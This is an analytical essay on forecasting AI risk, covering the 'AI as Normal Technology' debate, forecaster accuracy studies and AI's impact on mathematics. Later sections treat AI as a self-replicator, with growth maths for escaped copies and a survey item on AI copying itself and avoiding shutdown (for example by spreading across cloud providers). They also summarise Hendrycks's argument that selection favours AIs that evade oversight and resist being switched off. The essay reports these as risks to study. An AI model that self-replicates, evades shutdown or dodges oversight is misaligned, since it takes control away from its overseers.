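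Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide to "AI as Normal Technology" that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. This is a useful concession, because an accurate forecast about office software does not show that people could control an AI that was trying to evade them. Second Thoughts notes that their scenario also depends partly on people choosing to keep humans in the loop despite the temptation to remove them.

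Narayanan and Kapoor decline to put probabilities on any of this. But they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and how much that should worry a government depends on how likely AI is to be normal. They favour resilience, meaning institutions and defences that can absorb many kinds of shock, which they think would help against catastrophic risks too. A government doesn't need a probability estimate as long as resilience would be enough. But if some catastrophe would leave nobody to recover, the government has to judge how likely it is before choosing resilience over prevention.

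### An AI that improves AI

Two weeks before the essay came out, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Their group, the AI Futures Project, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their main objection is that AI will start to improve itself, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They expect that within 2 to 10 years AI will do enough AI research to speed up its own development, and that the resulting systems will speed it up further. Estimates of AI's limits based on today's systems would then be obsolete.

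The two sides disagree about what the slow development of self-driving cars shows. Narayanan and Kapoor see the two decades of work as evidence of a limit on how fast AI can progress. Alexander and his colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some can drive passably after ten or twenty hours. They conclude that self-driving cars took so long because AI learns much less than a person from the same amount of experience, and they see no reason why later systems should share that weakness.

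This is a good reply about driving, but it covers only some of the limits. Better learning would reduce the number of miles a car needs, but it would not by itself shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, or make a legislature vote sooner. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent AI could help there too, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that improving an AI system's technical design can't overcome the bottlenecks outside it, so they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. The two sides therefore disagree about how much an AI could achieve before it needed people's cooperation.

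The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive users of AI will set the pace, and it cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are already willing to use AI, and few regulations stop them from using their newest models in their own research. If self-improvement happens there, slow adoption elsewhere, such as a hospital taking twenty years to replace its software, won't delay it.

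The two sides disagree about how doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but much of that use was for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't accept that making a product available to hundreds of millions of people amounts to diffusion. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

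Alexander and his colleagues compare the dispute over catastrophic risk to the early days of COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers", who turned out to be right, saw that infections were rising exponentially in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that the world rarely changes so much, and that the most pessimistic forecasts relied on too many assumptions.

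The example shows that a base rate can mislead when the process behind it has already changed. But it was chosen with hindsight, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, when the alarm was unfounded. The growthers also had daily counts of infections, and people already knew that viruses spread from person to person. In 2025 there was no comparable count for self-improving AI, so the comparison mainly shows what kind of evidence would help.

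Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because the true risk may be zero and research might show that it is. They contrast it with nuclear war, where they think the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The project accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but sees this as a difference of degree. That seems right. Either way, a government can't safely assume that a risk is zero when it doesn't know whether it is.

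### Gradual change and continuity

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post from May 2026, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's view without relying on a sudden takeoff. It argues that they infer from AI's gradual impacts that it is continuous with past technologies, and from this continuity that it is normal. The post rejects the first inference because a change can take decades and still be unlike anything before it. Slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions, and would look much the same whether they were adopting a better typewriter or a replacement for their staff.

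The author therefore concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about speed, if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But electricity may be the wrong reference class for the eventual outcome, since earlier technologies helped people think and AI can do some of the thinking for them. The post uses chess as a precedent. After Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of a person and a computer, and argued for years that they beat the strongest computers playing alone. By about 2013, the person no longer improved the team's play.

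Chess is evidence against any general claim that people will always improve on a machine's work, but Narayanan and Kapoor already treat it as an exception because it rewards fast calculation so heavily. They expect people with simple tools to stay close to the best possible performance at tasks such as forecasting elections. Calculators and computers took over much mental arithmetic long ago, so it is also too strong to claim that AI is the first technology to do people's thinking. AI can do a wider range of thinking than those earlier tools, but such a difference can be gradual.

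The objection about continuity is sound, but it is less damaging than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already denied in their guide that they were sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They say they only want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. That advice can be right even if AI differs from electricity in some ways, but only if people can control AI as they control electricity. Electric motors don't resist being switched off, and gradual diffusion is not evidence about whether AI systems will.

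### A premise that can't lose

The opposite complaint came a week later. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, argues that people who worry about AI use its supposed difference to dismiss every comparison. Three examples show the pattern:

- People have controlled coerced populations for millennia, so they could control AI. The reply is that slaves had limited power and broadly human goals, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien.
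- Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, so there is little reason to expect it of AI. The reply is that enough intelligence would find a way.
- Companies are not firing their programmers to buy more computers, so AI is not yet improving itself. The reply is that a slightly better system would get round whatever is holding it back.

In each case, someone offers evidence from existing minds or machines, and someone else replies by describing a future system to which the evidence doesn't apply. Nobody has specified that system in detail, so the person replying can always say that it differs in whatever way the argument requires. AgentMa concludes that no observation can count against the premise, and that this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1% or 50%.

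AgentMa also thinks that arguments of this sort predict badly. The factions in the Russian revolutionary movement debated the questions that seemed decisive to them and missed those that later mattered for economic development, such as how to use knowledge scattered among millions of people. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives. If people can't explain the past with that evidence, they should expect to do worse at predicting an unprecedented machine by reasoning alone.

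The last argument also weakens the historical method. Economists have had a century to study electrification and still dispute why it was slow. Goldfarb, for example, contrasts his explanation for the delay with the common ones. Someone who says AI will spread slowly because electricity did has to assume that these disputed causes also apply to AI.

A commenter, Vivek S, gave the most useful answer to AgentMa. He thinks the history of other technologies is a pretty good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether AI will be able to do all human intellectual work. The fact that telephones and televisions never did that work doesn't show that AI won't, he argues, and AI has a much clearer way to do it than a telephone ever had. He sees no good alternative to conceptual reasoning for judging whether AI will disempower people, and he recommends humility about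 the results.

AgentMa's criticism is strongest against claims about superintelligence that give no date or mechanism. It applies less to the AI Futures Project, which named a mechanism and said it would operate within 2 to 10 years. If AI companies have automated most of their research by 2035 and progress is no faster, the group will have been wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor have also protected their view from some evidence, writing that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it because they are forecasting impact rather than capability. Unlike the AI Futures Project, they decline to give dates for what comes after the world they describe. A rapid transformation of the economy would still count heavily against their view.

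### What the 2026 figures bear on

The economic statistics so far fit slow diffusion. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He found that building them had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%.

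These figures measure spending on AI, and Furman deliberately left out any gain from using it. Data centres would have raised GDP during construction even if they then stood idle. Productivity, or output per hour of work, is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting. Furman sees faint signs of a small gain in productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

Furman had given more detail in July, in remarks that Feng Difan (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Has AI really raised productivity?). He thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Most firms were not yet using it on a large scale, and others had become less productive for now because they had hired people to work out how to use it. Perhaps 10% had found out how and gained a lot. He expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, well short of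 the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reaches similar conclusions from data up to about June. It finds that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The economists think the recent rise in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent productivity boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their existing capacity.

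This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of diffusion, but barely helps settle their disagreement with the AI Futures Project about superintelligence. Both expected small economic effects by now. The AI Futures Project expects the largest effects to come after AI starts improving itself. Suppose weak productivity figures in 2026 had a 95% chance if Narayanan and Kapoor were right, and an 80% chance if the AI Futures Project was right. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now raise the probability of Narayanan and Kapoor's from 50% to 54%.

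Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI was falling about 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, much steeper than the average.

Such a fall in price weakens the analogy with electricity, because factory owners had to finance expensive new equipment. It also makes running many AIs affordable, which matters if AI is to do research. But a low price doesn't remove the other obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A hospital won't buy a tool that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, even if the tool becomes 750 times cheaper. Epoch AI's estimate is also about the cost of passing tests, so it mostly measures the first stage in Narayanan's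 table.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is the published figure that bears most directly on self-improvement, and the closest equivalent so far to the Covid infection counts of early 2020. It is a much worse measure than those counts because it comes from one company, which sells the model, and relies on ratings by the company's own models.

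If the estimate is roughly right, it confirms the AI Futures Project's prediction that AI companies would adopt their own technology quickly, even if hospitals didn't. It also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that the field is nowhere close to self-improvement. But it doesn't show that the self-improvement loop has begun. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast, unless something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it down. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the work that people still lead, which may be the hardest part.

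If that share keeps rising without a matching acceleration in AI progress, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside bottlenecks set the pace. In a footnote to their guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

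## How forecasters have judged AI, and how accurate they were

Most of the forecasts in that dispute will take years to check, but some older forecasts about AI can be checked now. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, asked 169 people about the main threats to humanity. It has since compared some of their answers with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

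The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eighty participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts on world events. The other 89 were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The label "expert" covered well-published AI researchers, but also graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks.

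The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements among forecasters and minimal convergence. In a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The medians for a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, were 12% and 2.13%. The experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for every threat,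 but the gap was much wider for AI. Even the AI experts' estimates were far below Hubinger's, which was more than 10% within a decade.

### What had come due by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four of them asked how well AI would do on particular tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

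| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI. The superforecasters were further off, expecting AI to win its first Olympiad gold in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030.

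The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who failed to expect it would have missed them all. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, you could multiply the four ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

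Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some other topics, such as climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000.

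In each of these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen. Their better record on AI may therefore come partly from general optimism about technology, as well as from knowing more about AI.

The Institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, although they were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

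This result favors the outside view, at least in the loose sense of the term, since both rules use only the past record of the quantity being forecast. Any inside-view reasoning the participants added did not, on average, make them more accurate over three years. But the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change scores well on such questions until something changes.

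The two rules also give very different advice about AI. In 2022 no AI had won gold at the Olympiad, so the no-change rule would have implied that none would. Extending a trend can lead to startling forecasts. One participant in the follow-up study, who was worried about AI, argued that the growth in computing power, if it continued, implied a dramatic transformation. People who worry about AI thus also rely on trend extension, the rule that no forecaster beat, although sceptics sometimes speak as if the outside view always favours calm.

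The accuracy check didn't show whose long-range views to trust. The Institute divided participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and found that the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100 did not differ consistently. The correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck probably explains much of the difference between participants' scores, which would hide any real connection. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

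### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides had not talked enough. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while answering a dozen other questions. One participant said he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

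In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks the two groups argued on a forum and in video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

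The researchers asked participants how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

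Even this small change had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The tournament is a better guide to how much superforecasters and experts disagree than the gap between 0.12% and 20% in the second study, for which the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. In the tournament, the two groups' median forecasts for extinction differed by a factor of eight. The second study is more useful as a test of whether a long, well-organised argument between able people can resolve this kind of disagreement, and in this case it did not.

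The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists were close to what the other side had written for itself, so neither was arguing against a caricature. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought competition would make AI companies careless. The researchers acknowledge, though, that people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

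### What would change their minds

The researchers then looked for cruxes, questions that time would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. They and the participants thought of about 250 and collected forecasts on the most promising. These are some of the median answers:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
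|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

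The question in the top row did the most to bring the two sides together, though only slightly. Blake and Yael, both aliases, were a typical pair. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, which would widen their disagreement. If evaluators did not, Yael would come down to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Both thought the second result more likely, so on average they could expect the answer to narrow their gap by about one percentage point, or 5%.

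Because the sceptics thought the risk was low, they also had to regard evidence that would alarm them as unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think it more than 10% likely that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. This isn't a fault in the sceptics' reasoning, but it means that a sceptic who is asked which events they expect to change their mind will name very few, even if some events would change it a great deal.

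The wording of a crux can also be ambiguous. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked what it meant for an AI to avoid shutdown. The AI might only have to rent space from several cloud companies, so that if one deleted its copy, the others would survive. Or it might have to break into secure computing clusters, which would be far harder. Two people could therefore agree on every fact in 2030 and still disagree about whether an AI had avoided shutdown.

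If evaluators found such abilities, some of the concerned participants would worry more, because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, but others would worry less, because the tests would have worked and governments might act.

Their answers about AI disasters were even less stable. Asked for a quick forecast, the median concerned participant said that a series of escalating disasters would raise the risk to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on a similar question, the figure was 17%, lower than the risk they saw if no such disasters happened. With more time, they may have considered how people would respond to the disasters. These conditional estimates are much too unstable for anyone to rely on the exact numbers.

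For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves (superforecasters for the sceptics, alignment researchers for the concerned) would change their minds. The sceptics would not change their estimates at all if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly had in mind learning from people they trust, which is reasonable. But if the members of a group base their estimates on one another's, eleven similar estimates are much weaker evidence than eleven reached independently.

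### What did explain the gap

The two sides disagreed much more about how soon AI would matter than about how capable it would become. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

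The median probability of a bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. These medians are close, but the question covered a far longer period than the earlier one and also counted outcomes that many people would survive, such as the loss of half the population or a life so poor that people rated it below 4 out of 10.

The researchers also asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100, which helps to separate the two changes. The concerned said 32% and the sceptics 1%. Counting survivable disasters cut the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about 250 to 32, with the date unchanged. Part of the original gap was therefore about whether an AI could or would kill the last few people in remote places. The rest was mostly about timing, whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and whether people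 would stop them.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences between the two groups that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned forecasters started from what happened when more intelligent species arrived, especially the extinction of large mammals after humans came. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted unless somebody could demonstrate the danger in a real system.

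Both starting points are outside views, so part of this dispute was over which reference class to use. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arose. So a base rate can change someone's mind, provided they already accept the reference class it comes from.

Many of the sceptics also thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, even with a figure as low as 0.12%. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". If that is right, governments could act on some of the danger before the two sides agree. The argument wouldn't justify measures so costly that they make sense only if the risk is high.

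### The expert panel in 2026

The tournament recorded what people thought before ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute collects more recent views through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

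One question in that wave was in effect about which reference class AI belongs to. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at the level of electricity by 2040, 24% for agriculture, 11% for the rise of humans and 30% for anything below electricity. Electricity, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, therefore received the highest probability of any single level, but the two levels above it together received the same probability.

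Both groups had moved up the scale since the summer of 2025, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. For example, the median superforecaster expects AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert says 2030. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did. But the experts on this panel are a different and broader group, so the change may not mean that superforecasters now expect faster progress than the 2022 experts do.

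The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. Because that date is conditional, the overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. To count as AGI, a system must beat nine out of ten professionals at almost every useful task in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour.

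It is also a forecast of what other panellists will say, which has caused confusion before. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of an earlier question in *Introducing LEAP*, because the original wording had not made clear that the question asked panellists to predict other people's views.

The panel, like the tournament's forecasters, appears to underestimate AI progress. When the survey opened, the best model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had already happened.

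The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June, asked about catastrophe, which again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
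|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at thinking and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In these figures, the risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one, while the two sides in the 2023 study began about 250-fold apart. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 study involved different people and a worse outcome. Still, it suggests that two people could agree on how fast AI will improve and disagree widely about whether it will kill them.

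Superforecasters generally take the risk of harm from AI seriously. They put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The causes people mentioned most were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Some forecasters expected such events to frighten governments into action before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. This is a forecast about politics, and the history of earlier technologies offers a good deal of evidence about it, since most of them had accidents that people survived and learned from.

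### A base rate that broke

Davidson's forecast of AGI used the rate at which people solved notable conjectures, which is a clear recent example of a base rate that failed. AI Impacts had estimated that a conjecture has a half-life of about 100 years, which means that people solve about 0.7% of them a year. At that rate, someone would solve one problem from a list of 100 famous open problems roughly every 17 months.

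In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted solutions to the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. In the six months before December 2026, people and AI systems resolved 32 of them. The record for a whole year had been four, and the total from 1992 to 2025 was less than 32. The old base rate of 0.7 a year fits that total well, since it gives about 24 solutions over 34 years. For the six months before December 2026, it was too low by a factor of about 90.

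Luck can't explain 32 solutions in six months. Even at the record year's rate, you would expect two, and the chance of 32 or more would be less than one in 10²⁶. That calculation assumes that problems are solved independently of one another, which is no longer true. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were complete solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of the computing that OpenAI sells to ordinary subscribers.

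The past record is not much help in predicting how many problems will be solved next. The average since 1992 is fewer than two solutions a year, which implies about one in the next six months, even though 32 have just been solved. At the latest pace, the list would run out around the end of 2027. That estimate seems too simple as well, because the AI systems may have solved the easiest problems first. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried. To choose a figure between one and 32, a forecaster has to use inside-view reasoning about how fast the models are improving and why the remaining problems are hard.

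Mathematicians' own inside view was no better. The Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, says that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on a single line. One of the October papers proved that none of these zeros lies beyond a certain distance from the line. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined it coming without a proof of the full hypothesis. The full proof came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models.

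The people who knew most about the problems misjudged how soon they would be solved, because the change came from advances in AI rather than in mathematics. AI's record was a better guide. Five years earlier, AI systems had struggled with word problems for schoolchildren, and in the summer of 2025 they earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That trend suggested they would move on to research mathematics, although it would have been hard to predict when.

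The old base rate correctly measured how fast human mathematicians solve problems, and nobody specified "human" because there were no other mathematicians. The record of past technologies may rest on a similar unstated assumption, since people decided how to use every invention on Freitas-Groff's list. If AI systems come to make many of those decisions themselves, the record will be a worse guide, though the mathematics example doesn't show whether the true risk is higher or lower than the record suggests.

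Mathematics was also unusually easy for AI to change, because a computer can check many proofs and a proof doesn't need a factory, a clinical trial or a new law. In the same year, Furman found that AI's effect on American productivity was still hard to detect. Base rates failed for mathematics but held for productivity, as you would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that invention can move much faster than adoption.

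The participants in the 2023 study had said in advance how much a breakthrough in mathematics should change their estimates of the risk from AI. The median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, and at 0.10% if it did not. The median concerned participant would put it at 20% if AI solved them and about 24% if it did not. The sceptics had also thought the breakthrough more likely than the concerned participants had. They all gave these forecasts after at most ten minutes' thought, and probably no one was picturing AI solving hundreds of problems in a day.

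## The theory of AI as a self-replicating system

People have also decided how many copies of each invention to make. The number of cars depends on how many cars people build and scrap, so it would fall if the factories closed. The number of replicators depends on how fast they copy themselves and how fast the copies are removed. If AI systems came to copy themselves without permission, they would be more like viruses than cars in this respect, and the safety record of tools would be a worse guide to the risk they pose.

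### The threshold at one

Let *R* be the average number of copies that each copy makes before something removes it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. If there are *N* copies at the start, the number after *g* generations is

*N* × *R*ᵍ

With 1,000 copies and an *R* of 1.1, there are about 117,000 after 50 generations. With an *R* of 0.9, there are about 5.

The speed of the defenders alone can determine whether *R* is above or below 1. Suppose an escaped AI copies itself once every ten days. If defenders take nine days on average to find and delete a copy, *R* is 0.9, and if they take eleven days, it is 1.1.

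With most technologies, experience on a small scale is a fair guide to a slightly larger one. Ten per cent more cars will cause roughly ten per cent more crashes. But a replicator's outbreaks all end by themselves when *R*, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is below 1, and can keep growing when it is above 1. At an *R* of 0.9, a thousand escaped copies produce about 9,000 more in total and then die out. Someone who had watched a hundred such outbreaks would have seen every one die out, but could infer almost nothing from them about a new version with an *R* of 1.1.

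A few failed escapes don't even show that *R* is below 1. If copies arise at random and *R* is 1.1, the line that starts from a single copy still dies out about 82% of the time, and five such escapes would all fail about 38% of the time.

Forecasters can learn more from small outbreaks by measuring their size than by only noting that they ended. If *R*, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 0.5, an escaped copy leads on average to one more in total. At 0.9 it leads to nine more, and at 0.99 to 99 more. Larger successive outbreaks would therefore be a warning that *R* might be approaching 1, even if none had yet done serious harm.

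*R* measures spread, not damage. Cold viruses exceed the threshold every winter without endangering humanity. Growth above the threshold also cannot last forever, because suitable computers run out and defenders respond.

### Hendrycks's argument

A population of identical copies can grow, but it can't adapt. The best-known case that AI will adapt comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection:

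- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three conditions, none of which requires DNA. He expects companies and armies to adapt AI agents to different jobs, and developers to reuse the designs and data of earlier models. He also expects customers to adopt some systems more than others, and competitors to imitate the successful ones. Retention requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones, so selection can act on AI systems that never copy themselves. He compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology underlying Chrome.

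He then argues that selection will favour selfish systems, meaning ones that behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Companies that let AI make decisions without checking each one will work faster and more cheaply than their rivals, so competition will push people to give up oversight. Some companies will also loosen the rules they give their AI. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to do better. Military rivalry has the same effect, since no government wants a weaker system than its enemy's.

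Some selfish traits could spread without anyone choosing them. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in a company's daily work that removing it would be disruptive. When the company cuts back, it is more likely to keep the second. He concludes that it won't be enough for some developers to build safe AI, because systems that behave less ethically will outcompete theirs. AI systems could also go through many generations in minutes, while human generations take decades.

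He argues that competition already erodes safety, citing AI's move from programs such as Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to systems that even their makers don't fully understand. This shift shows developers trading transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems are selfish, which is the more disputed part of the argument.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks cites an equation by the geneticist George Price as the formal basis for applying natural selection outside biology. It gives the change in the average of any trait *z* from one generation to the next:

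change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + *D*

Here *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and *W* is the average of *w* over the population. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. *D* is the average difference between a new copy and its parent.

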